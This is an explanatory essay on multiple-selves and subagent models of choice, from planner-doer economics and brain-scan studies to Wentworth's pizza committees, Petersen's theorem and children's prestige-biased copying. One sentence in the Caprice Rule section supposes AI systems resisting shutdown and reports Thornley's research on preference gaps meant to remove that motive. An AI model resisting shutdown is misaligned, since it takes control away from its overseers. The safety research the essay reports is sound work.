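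Fudenberg and Levine's model also explains why many people turn down small bets that are in their favour. The economist Matthew Rabin pointed out that if people judged every bet by its effect on their lifetime wealth, anyone that cautious would also have to refuse large bets with hugely favourable odds. In the model, people control their spending by keeping most of their money in the bank and carrying little cash. They spend a small win straight away, so they judge a small bet by what it adds to one evening's spending. They save most of a large win, so they judge a large bet by what it does for the rest of their lives.

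### The same menu choices from one self or two

Fudenberg and Levine prove that their game between selves has the same solution as a problem with one decision-maker, who maximises lifetime utility minus the cost of self-control. They say that readers may think of the model as a single self with two subsystems.

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, go in the opposite direction. They start with a single-agent model of temptation by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer and turn it into a contest between a planner and a doer. In the single-agent model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses a dish from it. An ordinary utility maximiser never minds extra dishes, since she can ignore them. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner may prefer a shorter menu. She values a menu A at

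U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over all the dishes on the menu. Here u measures how good a dish seems to her in advance, and v measures how tempting it is at the table. She chooses the dish with the highest total of u and v. The last term is the pull of the most tempting dish, so she loses something when she picks a less tempting one.

Suppose refusing dessert has a u and a v of 0, and eating it has a u of −2 and a v of 1. Refusing scores 0 and eating scores −1, so she refuses. The menu is worth 0 − 1 = −1 to her, while a menu without dessert is worth 0. The result is the same as in Fudenberg and Levine's model when g is 0.1.

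Bénabou and Pycia instead imagine a doer who cares only about v and a planner who cares about u + v. Both exert effort to get their way, and each wins with a probability equal to their share of the total effort. In this example, the doer gains 1 if the person eats the dessert and the planner gains 1 if she refuses it. Because their stakes are equal, they exert equal effort and each wins half the time. The person expects to eat the dessert on half of her visits and loses 2 each time she does, so the menu is again worth −1.

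Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two values match for every menu. The proof covers only two periods, though they expect it to extend to more. An economist therefore cannot tell whether someone has one self or two from how much she would pay to avoid a temptation. What she then chooses to eat is more informative, because Gul and Pesendorfer's diner always refuses the temptation and Bénabou and Pycia's gives in half the time. But occasional lapses don't prove that she has two selves, because a single self would also lapse sometimes if some evenings were more tempting than others.

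A defender of the standard account can use this result to keep a single stable ranking, as long as it ranks menus instead of dishes. This defence still rules out some choices. Someone who prefers a menu with only fruit to a menu with only cake must rank a menu with both between the two, or tied with one of them. Another of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms fails if self-control gets harder in the way Fudenberg and Levine suggest, so experiments could in principle show which of the two models is right.

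### When one lapse predicts the next

Ainslie puts no central self in charge of a person. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003), he criticises theories that treat willpower as a kind of strength the self can add to its weaker motives. He argues that these theories need something that decides when to use this strength and can act against the strongest desire of the moment. They also don't explain why someone can resist cake but not cigarettes. Fudenberg and Levine similarly don't specify what the long-run self does to change the short-run self's tastes.

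*Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) describes in more detail how successive selves could bargain instead. With the same dessert and a β of 0.8, eating tonight is worth 10 − 0.8 × 12 = 0.4 to the person as she sits at the table, so she would like to eat. But each dessert on a later night is worth 0.8 × (10 − 12) = −1.6 to her now, so she wants her later selves to refuse. One later lapse would lose her four times what she gains tonight, so she should refuse whenever she thinks eating tonight raises the chance of one by more than a quarter.

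This resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating because each expects the other to retaliate against a defection. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but Ainslie and Monterosso argue that the prospect of later lapses has the same effect, because a self that gives in would lose the future restraint it hopes for.

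They illustrate the role of expectations with a smoker who is trying to quit. Suppose an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She then has no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after tonight, one cigarette seems harmless, so she still has no reason to refuse. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her future is in doubt, so its value must come from what she learns from it about her later choices.

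Such bargains can easily collapse. Two people with the same tastes may behave differently if one expects to keep her rule and the other expects to break it, because each expectation tends to be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Levine see it as an advantage that their own model usually gives a single prediction. Rules can also become compulsive. A dieter who treats every exception as a precedent may be unable to enjoy a slice of cake at her own wedding.

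Ainslie's theory relies on the shape of the hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose someone who divides a reward by one plus the number of days of delay can have 56 today or 100 tomorrow, and will face the same choice in each of the next two weeks. This is how she values the rewards today:

| | The smaller reward | The larger reward a day later |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 56.00 | 50.00 |
| Next week | 7.00 | 11.11 |
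| The week after | 3.73 | 6.25 |
| Total | 66.73 | 67.36 |

She takes the 56 if she considers only this week, but prefers to wait each time if she has to choose for all three weeks together. Someone who discounts exponentially would make the same choice in both cases, because each extra week of delay reduces the value of both rewards by the same proportion.

Ainslie and Monterosso cite an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one for each of five weeks. The students picked the larger, later reward more often when they chose once for all five weeks than when they chose again each week, both for money and for food. Ainslie and Monterosso found the same pattern in eight rats, which tolerated more delay for sugar water when one choice fixed the rewards for three trials in a row.

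These results support a curved discount function, but they don't show that selves bargain, because Fudenberg and Levine's model predicts the same results without bargaining. In that model, someone with a g of 0.3 eats a dessert offered on its own. If she must decide tonight about five weekly desserts at once, refusing still loses her only 3, because tonight's short-run self doesn't care about the other four. Eating all five would lose her 10, so she refuses.

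Another result fits Ainslie's theory better. Kirby and Guastello merely suggested to some students that their current choices might predict their later ones. These students also became more patient, although the effect was smaller than when one choice covered all five weeks. The suggestion changed neither the rewards nor the delays, so only the students' expectations about themselves should have changed. But they might have taken the suggestion as a hint about which answer the experimenters wanted.

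Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, objects to the usual way of dividing people into momentary agents because it leaves no role for an agent who lasts over time. On such accounts, today's self can influence later selves only by changing their incentives or removing their options. Gold turns to theories of team reasoning, in which members of a group ask what "we" should do, instead of what each should do given how the others will behave. A woman who thought about her desserts this way could refuse each one because it makes her worse off over her life as a whole, without needing to fear setting a precedent.

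### Two systems in the scanner

Since choices alone often can't distinguish the models, evidence from the brain might help. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 study in which Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that would come at least two weeks later. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the end of the session to six weeks later. Afterwards the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it.

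McClure and colleagues suspected that β and δ in the discounting formula come from different parts of the brain. They expected emotional regions to respond mainly to immediate rewards, and regions used for calculation and planning to respond equally to all the choices.

The scans fitted this prediction. Several emotional regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Both of these regions are closely linked to the dopamine system. The planning regions, at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, were active whatever the delays, and more so for difficult choices. In choices that included a payment that day, the planning regions were more active than the emotional ones when people chose to wait, and about equally active when people took the early payment. McClure and colleagues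 compared the planning regions to the provident ant in Aesop's fable and the emotional regions to the impulsive grasshopper.

But most people value money today more than the same money later, so a brain region that simply tracks how much someone values a reward would also respond more strongly to an immediate one. McClure and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that everyone's valuations fell by 7.5% for each week of delay. That correction does not remove the extra weight on the present that β measures.

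Kable and Glimcher (2007) tested the alternative in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. People chose between $20 immediately and larger sums after delays of up to six months, and Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the delayed payments. Activity in the ventral striatum and neighbouring regions followed these valuations, falling slowly with delay in patient people and quickly in impatient people. If these regions belonged to an impatient self, their activity should have fallen more steeply than the person's own valuations did. Kable and Glimcher concluded that the regions track the value of rewards at every delay.

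Later studies mostly support them. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis of scanning studies, compared the regions that are active when people make impatient choices with those that track the value of a reward. The two networks largely overlapped. The analysis found no region that was consistently more active when people chose to wait, which counts against a theory in which patience has its own system.

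*Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found that part of the ventral striatum was more active when teenagers chose the larger, later reward, the opposite of what we would expect if the striatum drove impulsive choices. The researchers suggest that these teenagers usually preferred the early reward, so they waited only when the later one was especially valuable to them.

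The two-system reading still survives in *Prefrontal-Striatal Mechanisms of Behavioral Impulsivity During Consumption of Delayed Real Liquid Rewards*, which links the ventral striatum to impulsive choices and the prefrontal cortex to self-controlled ones. A 2012 review, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, reports that researchers disagreed about what each region contributes to choices about delay. Prefrontal regions may well help people wait, for instance by helping them imagine the later reward. Patience would then be partly a skill, and explaining it would not require a separate self with its own goals.

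A person with a single value signal may still make inconsistent plans, because the signal itself may fall hyperbolically with delay. Ainslie and Monterosso expect the brain to value all rewards on a common scale, because interests that compete for control of the same body need some way to compare what they offer. Kable and Glimcher's result is therefore evidence against an impatient self with its own brain region, but it is compatible with bargaining between successive interests.

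### The future self as another person

Jamison and Wegener (2009), in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, look for a different division in the brain. They propose that people think about their future selves in literally the same way they think about other people. To predict what a friend will do, we try to imagine her beliefs and wishes. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Jamison and Wegener think we also use it to predict and sympathise with ourselves next year. If a distant future self is as hard to imagine as a distant acquaintance, we will tend to neglect that self's interests.

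Their evidence comes mainly from overlapping brain activity. When people think about others' minds, scans show activity in the temporal poles, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction (an area above and behind the ear). Five studies found activity in much the same regions when people imagined their own futures. In another study, Wegener and colleagues offered 16 people a fixed immediate payment or a larger one after a week, a month or a year, and adjusted the later amounts until each person was nearly indifferent between the two. Activity around the temporoparietal junction fell as the delay grew. It fell further in people who demanded more money to wait a year, with a correlation of 0.74.

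This correlation comes from a very small sample. Jamison and Wegener also acknowledge that the temporoparietal junction is active in tasks that have nothing to do with other minds, so we cannot tell from its activity what someone is thinking about. The review they cite for the overlap also covers remembering one's past and finding one's way, so the overlap alone does not show that we treat our future selves as other people.

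An experiment that interfered with the region gives stronger evidence that it matters for patience. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the region and then examined how people valued delayed rewards. They concluded that the region helps people wait by strengthening their focus on future events that concern them. People could focus on their own future this way without regarding their future self as someone else.

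Jamison and Wegener admit that behaviour alone would not settle the question. Suppose some people choose between $10 for themselves and a package of $8 for themselves and $4 for a stranger. Others choose between $10 now and a package of $8 now and $4 later. An experimenter could adjust the delay until the same share of people chose the package in both cases, but the match would provide almost no evidence about whether the two groups had thought about their choices in the same way. Jamison and Wegener propose to test whether people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting themselves, and whether patients with damage to the temporoparietal junction discount the future unusually steeply.

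They also draw the moral conclusion that societies, which stop people from seriously harming their neighbours, might also protect future selves from present ones, for example with subsidies for saving or waiting periods before major decisions. Brain scans alone wouldn't be enough to support this argument. A woman who spends her savings will remember doing so and live with the result, which gives her a claim to decide how they are spent that she doesn't have over a neighbour's money.

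### An economic agent need not be a person

Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, thinks that divided brains pose no threat to economic theory. In *The Economic Agent*, Ross (2012) argues that an economic agent is only whatever we assign a utility function to. He compares this to income, which economists define as the most a person could have spent during the year without ending it poorer. A worker's payslip shows her salary rather than this figure. We don't fault economists for that, and Ross thinks we shouldn't fault them for using agents that differ from the people we meet.

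He finds support in the history of economics. Nineteenth-century economists described agents who had bodies and feelings and sought pleasure. By the 1940s, Paul Samuelson was constructing preferences from observed demand and had denied any professional interest in the psychology behind it. An economist who follows Samuelson need not assume that each human body has exactly one agent.

If a brain contains modules that compete for control, an economist may treat each module as an agent and model their interaction as she would a market. Ross places Glimcher's work in this tradition because it uses economic tools to describe how the brain compares rewards. Ross opposes a more ambitious programme that would replace economic agents with psychological and neural processes.

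Ross defends economic theory well in his reply, but also concedes a good deal to the subagent account, because a theory that applies equally to modules, people and firms doesn't imply that a whole person has one stable set of goals. A person's behaviour then determines whether a single utility function fits her for a lifetime or only briefly.

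## Incomplete preferences represented as a committee of subagents

Planners and doers disagree mainly about when to enjoy things. People can also feel torn between options that are all available today, such as two careers, and may have no preference between them. Such a person's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, models such a person as a committee of subagents who can each veto a change. He later argued that the subagents would do better to merge into one agent. Critics replied that a person can keep incomplete preferences without ending up worse off. It is unclear whether the subagents correspond to real parts of anyone's mind.

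### A diner who keeps the pizza she has

In Wentworth's pizza example, a diner would swap a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and would swap either of those for a pizza with both. But she won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. Nobody can use her as a money pump, because every swap she accepts adds a topping, and she never gives one up.

This looks like a tie between pepperoni and mushrooms. If it were, we could give the two pizzas the same utility and assume she doesn't bother to swap things she likes equally. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a test that distinguishes a tie from a gap, where someone has no preference between two things but doesn't like them equally either. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she likes them equally,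 adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has a gap.

We can apply the same test to the diner by offering her pepperoni with extra cheese, which she likes better than ordinary pepperoni. If she has mushrooms and still refuses to swap, no utility function fits. Mushrooms would have to tie with both pepperoni pizzas, although one of these is better than the other. (Wentworth's original four pizzas don't include this test, so a utility function with a tie would fit them.)

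### Building the committee

Two members are enough to reproduce the diner's choices. One mainly wants pepperoni and the other mainly wants mushrooms, and both like extra cheese:

| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni lover | Utility to the mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 0 |
| Pepperoni with extra cheese | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni and mushrooms | 4 | 4 |

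The committee accepts a swap if at least one member gains and neither loses. It swaps plain cheese for mushrooms, because the mushroom lover gains 2 and the pepperoni lover loses nothing. It won't swap mushrooms for pepperoni, even with extra cheese, because the mushroom lover would fall from 2 to 1 and would veto it. The pepperoni lover vetoes swaps from pepperoni to mushrooms.

Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is known in mathematics as the order dimension. It is 1 for someone who can rank everything, and 2 for the diner.

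Some preferences need a committee of more than two members. Suppose someone always accepts an extra topping but never gives one up, and the toppings are ham, olives and onions. She won't swap ham alone for olives and onions, so some member must value ham alone more than that pair. Likewise, some member must value olives alone more than ham and onions. These must be different members, because every member likes a pair of toppings at least as much as either one alone, so a member with both preferences would value ham more than olives and also olives more than ham. By the same reasoning, another member must value onions alone more than ham and olives, so the committee needs three members.

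Wentworth thinks gaps matter because what people want often depends on how they got where they are. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat New York as two states, one for each route. But nobody can change the route they took, so they never choose between these two states, and their preferences have a gap there.

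Financial markets work in a similar way. As prices move, some traders get richer and others poorer, and those who gain never agree to give their gains back. The market as a whole may therefore hold different assets even if prices return to where they started. This means a market can be very hard to exploit without a utility function of its own.

Human behaviour also seems to depend heavily on its history. Wentworth therefore proposes that people usually choose roughly as a committee of utility maximisers would. He would bet that a complete map of a brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one. He offers this as a hypothesis and cites no experiments for it.

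### What the vetoes cost

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, rejected part of this argument. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

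A simplified version of their example shows how vetoes can leave both subagents worse off. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and get one offer, to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. They veto both swaps, so David expects a utility of 2 and John expects 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead, so David expects 2.5 and John 2.

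This agreement works because the two swaps are equally likely. If the anchovy offer came only 40% of the time when they had mushroom, David would give up anchovy more often than he gained it, and would be worse off than before. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. As soon as they sign the contract, John gives up his veto for good, and they draw lots so that David has a 40% chance of giving up his.

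| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| John gives up his, David has a 40% chance of doing so | 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The chance of anchovy is now the same as it was without a contract. The only change is that a 20% chance of mushroom has become a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

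After the draw, a single utility function fits the committee's choices. If David loses his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee ranks anchovy and pepperoni equally, both above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any committee with such gaps in its preferences can gain from a contract like this, so only committees that act like one utility maximiser are stable.

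They list several weaknesses in their own argument. The members might disagree about which offers are likely, so that no set of odds suits both. The members also consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they vote on each swap. Readers of the post added that contracts can be expensive, and that negotiators who hide what they know from each other sometimes miss deals that would benefit both.

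Enforcement seems a bigger problem if the committee is inside one person. David would like his veto back once he has an anchovy pizza, but two friends can hold each other to a contract. No court can enforce an agreement between one person's subagents, so they would need something like a commitment device, or the fear of setting a precedent, which Ainslie describes. If such a bargain holds, the person's choices should look consistent, like the shopping of a couple who never change how much weight they give each other's wishes.

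### A rule that looks ahead

Thornley objects that the committee loses out only because its rule is to refuse any swap that lowers some member's utility, whatever might come next. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposes the Caprice Rule instead. The agent compares whole sequences of swaps and rejects a sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for one. It may then choose any remaining sequence.

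Suppose John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy now, with a 60% chance that somebody will then offer them pepperoni in exchange. Accepting the anchovy, and then the pepperoni if it is offered, is worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John. Keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. The rule therefore requires them to accept the anchovy, and they need no contract. If the chance of pepperoni is 40%, the same plan is worth 2.6 to David but 1.8 to John. Neither choice is better for both, so the rule allows either.

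An agent that follows this rule can keep the gaps in its preferences without missing any gain it could foresee. A short-sighted agent might still miss one, but Thornley points out that it would never notice and so would have no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore needs a far-sighted designer to build a short-sighted agent. They suggest that evolution might be such a designer. Thornley grants that the designer might do well to fill in some gaps, but only if it can predict which opportunities will come up. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and is equally likely to face a situation that penalises choosing A or one that penalises choosing B. It will lose out half the time whichever it chooses, so committing it to one in advance doesn't help.

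Thornley hopes to build AI systems with a preference gap between being shut down and continuing to run, so that they would have no reason to resist being switched off. The plan would fail if capable agents always filled in their preference gaps.

### Petersen's theorem and the mule

Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent first rules out any plan that is worse than another still available. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that an agent who plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle in which it strictly prefers each option to the next. Gustafsson, by contrast, counts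 completeness among the requirements that his money-pump arguments support.

Following the rule might still gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, until it behaved as if they were complete. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach it. But it may have picked that direction arbitrarily, so we can't conclude that it prefers hay.

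Wentworth was not persuaded by Petersen's post. He replied in a discussion of it that the agent settles on a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences disappear at once instead of gradually. Petersen answered that the agent may choose differently when it faces the same options again.

Petersen's reply suggests a way to detect gaps from choices. The diner first chooses among ordinary pepperoni, pepperoni with extra cheese, and mushrooms. She may pick either of the last two, which a utility function that ties them would also predict. She then chooses among pepperoni with extra cheese, ordinary mushrooms, and mushrooms with extra cheese. If the first two were tied, she would have to pick the mushrooms with extra cheese. If there is a gap between them, she may still pick the pepperoni.

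An agent that meets options it hadn't imagined may have to avoid anything worse than what it turned down earlier, which can settle a choice between options it cannot compare. Petersen proves that if a diner can rank the pepperoni pizzas and rank the mushroom pizzas, but can never compare across the two groups, at least one pizza from each group always remains open to her. His proof doesn't cover cases that combine unimagined options with chance events. He also argues that gaps in the agent's preferences survive when it foresees everything, but this is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

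Petersen's result makes it hard to call preferences irrational merely because they are incomplete. But it assumes planning skill that people often lack. The gym members who went much less often than they expected could not have predicted their own choices well enough to follow such a rule.

### The same gaps without a committee

Wentworth's construction gives a committee for any preferences without cycles, whether they belong to a person, a company or a simple computer program. A committee that reproduces someone's choices is therefore not evidence that she has parts. Petersen similarly notes that building one agent out of several subagents is different from building a single agent with gaps in its preferences.

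The diner may have a single set of tastes and just be unsure how much she likes mushrooms. Suppose plain cheese is worth 0 to her, pepperoni 2, pepperoni with extra cheese 3, and a pizza with both toppings 5, while mushrooms are worth somewhere between 1 and 4. If she swaps only when the new pizza is definitely better, she makes every choice in the first table.

Economists use similar models. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so some options may not be comparable. They show how to use data on a population's choices to reject the claim that everyone has complete preferences, and apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a person lacks a preference when she isn't confident enough in the relevant beliefs, given how much is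 at stake. She might choose between two restaurants on a hunch, but be unable to choose between two operations.

Assigning each option a range of values cannot reproduce every committee's preferences. Suppose the diner refuses to swap mushrooms for pepperoni with extra cheese, and also refuses to swap pepperoni for mushrooms with extra cheese. The first refusal requires the top of the range for mushrooms to reach at least the bottom of the range for pepperoni with extra cheese. If extra cheese definitely improves either pizza, the whole range for mushrooms with extra cheese must then lie above the range for ordinary pepperoni, so she should accept the second swap. Her refusals still don't require two subagents, because a single person may be unsure how to weigh one topping against the other. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* proves that without completeness, the usual theory of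 choice under uncertainty represents a person with a set of expected utilities instead of one. The mathematics doesn't determine whether each member of that set is a subagent or one way of resolving the person's doubts.

An efficient brain might evolve more easily if it were made of goal-directed parts, since it would stay hard to exploit while the parts changed. This would support the committee model, but the evidence would have to come from biology, because the diner's choices would be the same with or without such parts.

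### Subagents that do something

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) proposes a mechanism in which the mind is made of a general planner, many habits, and "protectors" that try to prevent a repeat of past disasters. The idea of protectors comes from Internal Family Systems, a type of psychotherapy. On this view, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, is a disagreement between subagents.

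Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help select actions. Different brain systems bid for or against an action, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. A bored person may want to let her mind wander, but her habit of looking at her phone produces a stronger bid because it has often been rewarding. She can strengthen support for a new habit by vividly imagining its benefits, which adds bids from systems that respond to those benefits.

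In Wentworth's committee, every member has a veto. Sotala's subagents differ in influence, and their influence changes with the situation, although a powerful protector can block an action by itself. His account can therefore predict when a person's behaviour will change. Sotala cites a review by Redgrave and colleagues reporting that habits tend to take over after long practice, when a task is predictable, and under stress. Rats under chronic stress keep responding in the old way after the reward has lost its value. Sotala also expects people to change a habit quickly if the new behaviour is clearly better, and slowly if its benefits are distant or uncertain.

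Research on habits is good evidence that more than one process controls behaviour. It is weaker evidence that these processes are subagents with goals, since an animal that ignores a change in the value of its reward doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Sotala himself says that calling a habit a subagent is a drastic simplification.

His protectors are harder to test, because the theory will fit anybody if we can add a protector whenever someone behaves oddly. In one invented example, a man called Eric grew up in a home where disagreement was unsafe, so a protector makes him agree to every request. When he takes on too much, another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for favours. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. But a man who agrees to every request might be exhausted simply because he has too much to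 do.

### How many selves does it take to explain anything?

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how many rankings are needed to explain a person's choices if a different ranking can apply to each menu. They start with a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking explains both choices, because it would put steak and chicken in the same order on both menus. Two rankings can explain them, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Her switch is also sensible, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs may be good enough to trust with a steak.

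But two rankings would fit whatever she did. Three dishes make four menus with a real choice, and there are 24 possible ways to choose from them. A single ranking fits only six. To fit any of the 24, we take a dish she does not pick from the full menu and put it second in both rankings. If she picks steak from the full menu, for example, we can put chicken second:

- Steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs.
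- Frog's legs first, then chicken, then steak.

Whenever she picks steak or frog's legs, the ranking with that dish on top explains her choice. She can pick chicken only from a menu of two, and the ranking whose top dish is missing from that menu explains that choice. Kalai and colleagues prove that the same method works for any number of options, with one ranking fewer than there are options. A person choosing among 20 dishes therefore never needs more than 19 selves, so a theory that allows her 19 can't rule out any pattern of choices.

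They also prove that as the number of options grows, the share of choice patterns that can be explained with fewer rankings than this maximum shrinks towards zero. Assuming a small number of selves is therefore restrictive, and it would be impressive if two rankings explained someone's choices from a long menu.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices can still overstate how many motives they have. Kalai and colleagues describe a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Explaining her choices takes three rankings with eight slices and ten with 1,000, yet her only motive may be to avoid looking greedy. Another example is a voter who always picks the middle candidate. With 100 candidates, explaining his choices takes more than 40 rankings, although he may just be balancing two opposed considerations each time. Kalai and colleagues admit that their measure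 is crude, and that an explanation also depends on having a simple rule for when each ranking applies.

The voter suggests letting all the selves influence every decision. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found much the same problem with models of this kind. Even if a researcher knows how the selves' preferences combine, the model typically rules out no behaviour unless she limits the number of selves. They measure irrationality by counting the times a person's choices violate the principle that adding or removing an unchosen option shouldn't matter. The more violations, the more selves an explanation may need. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they showed that under one further assumption, five selves per violation are almost always enough.

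The objection that enough selves can explain anything is therefore largely correct for models that let a researcher add selves freely. It doesn't apply in the same way to Wentworth's committee, because a committee whose members all have vetoes can never make a series of swaps that leads back to where it started, however many members it has. The objection is also weaker against the beta-delta formula, which describes a series of selves with only two numbers and predicts which way they will change their minds.

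Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves are involved. For a household, researchers can count the adults. For one person, they would need evidence other than the choices they are trying to explain, such as an experiment that disables one supposed subagent without affecting the others.

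## Children who copy the person others watch

The imitation account is an attempt to explain where a person's goals come from, whereas the models of planners, doers and committees take those goals as given. Some of the evidence for it comes from young children. They favour the choices of adults whom other people watch, and they copy steps that serve no purpose. Anthropologists have also described farmers who follow local custom without knowing what the alternatives would yield. But a utility maximiser would often copy too, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

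### Ten seconds of attention

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, showed videos to 23 children aged about three and four. In one video, two adults played with a toy in different ways on opposite sides of a room. Two bystanders came in, stood between them and watched only one for ten seconds. Each adult appeared alone in later videos. One put coloured balls into a new toy and the other put in blocks. One drank blue water and made a disgusted face at yellow water, while the other did the opposite. After each video, the experimenters offered the child the same choice.

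The odds that children copied an adult were 2.37 times higher if the bystanders had watched that adult. This corresponds to copying the watched adult about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The odds ratio was 8.25 for the toy and 4.09 for food and drink, but both figures are very imprecise because there were so few children. The bystanders' attention had no detectable effect on which of two objects the children called a "stroop", a made-up word that each adult had used for a different object.

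In a second study, 48 children saw three bystanders watch one of two women. Some children saw this while the women were drawing and building things, and others while they were eating and drinking. When a later task was of the same kind, the children copied the watched woman about 69% of the time, an odds ratio of 4.75. When it was of the other kind, they copied her about 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. One task used a machine with two handles that gave out stickers. Each woman reached for a different handle, and the video stopped before she touched it, so the children had no evidence about which one worked. (Both did.)

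The children seem to have copied the watched woman because they took the bystanders' attention as a sign of skill at whatever she was doing. They don't seem to have copied her because they liked her, since they were no more likely to choose her as a playmate. They don't seem to have reasoned about it consciously either, since only 22 of the 48 would say which woman the bystanders had looked at, and only 12 of those were right. If the bystanders had simply made her more memorable, the children should have copied her on both kinds of task.

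Chudek and colleagues changed only who was watched, but a child who has never tried either drink may reasonably guess that the woman others watch eating and drinking knows which is nicer. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that children copy other people's goals. To find out whether the children had acquired a new taste, the experimenters would have had to let them try both drinks before choosing.

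### Paying for lessons with deference

Chudek and colleagues were testing a theory from Henrich and Gil-White (2001), *The evolution of prestige*. The theory starts by assuming that natural selection favoured people who copied the most successful members of their group. A young man who wants to learn to hunt could work out for himself how to make bows, track animals and approach them, but he would learn much faster by copying the best hunter. To do so, he has to spend a lot of time near this hunter, who has no particular reason to put up with him. So he offers help, gifts and praise in return for the chance to watch.

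The best hunter is often hard to identify, because even very good hunters can go a long time without a large kill. But once other learners have chosen their teachers, a newcomer can see whom they defer to and copy that person, a shortcut called prestige bias. The newcomer also can't tell which habits make the great hunter successful, so he may copy the hunter's diet and lucky charm as well as his bow. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field. But the children in the second study copied the watched woman only on tasks like the one they had seen her do.

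Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. A school bully and a star athlete may both get their way, but other pupils avoid the bully and try to spend time with the athlete. As Chellappoo (2021) explains in *Rethinking prestige bias*, the theory can also account for modesty in admired people, who have a reason to be pleasant because their followers are free to leave.

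In this theory, a learner wants an expert's approval because it gives him access to the expert's skill. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of research on the theory, cites a study of students working on projects in groups of four. Those who thought they knew little gave more help to the members they saw as experts. The review also notes that if many people defer to the same expert, each gets little of the expert's time, so deferring may not be worthwhile.

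People may also copy because they want approval for its own sake. If so, how much they copy should depend on who is watching, and they may stick with a worse method if the people they admire use it. Someone who copies to learn a skill should copy just as much when nobody is looking, and should stop when she finds a better method.

### Useless steps that chimpanzees skip

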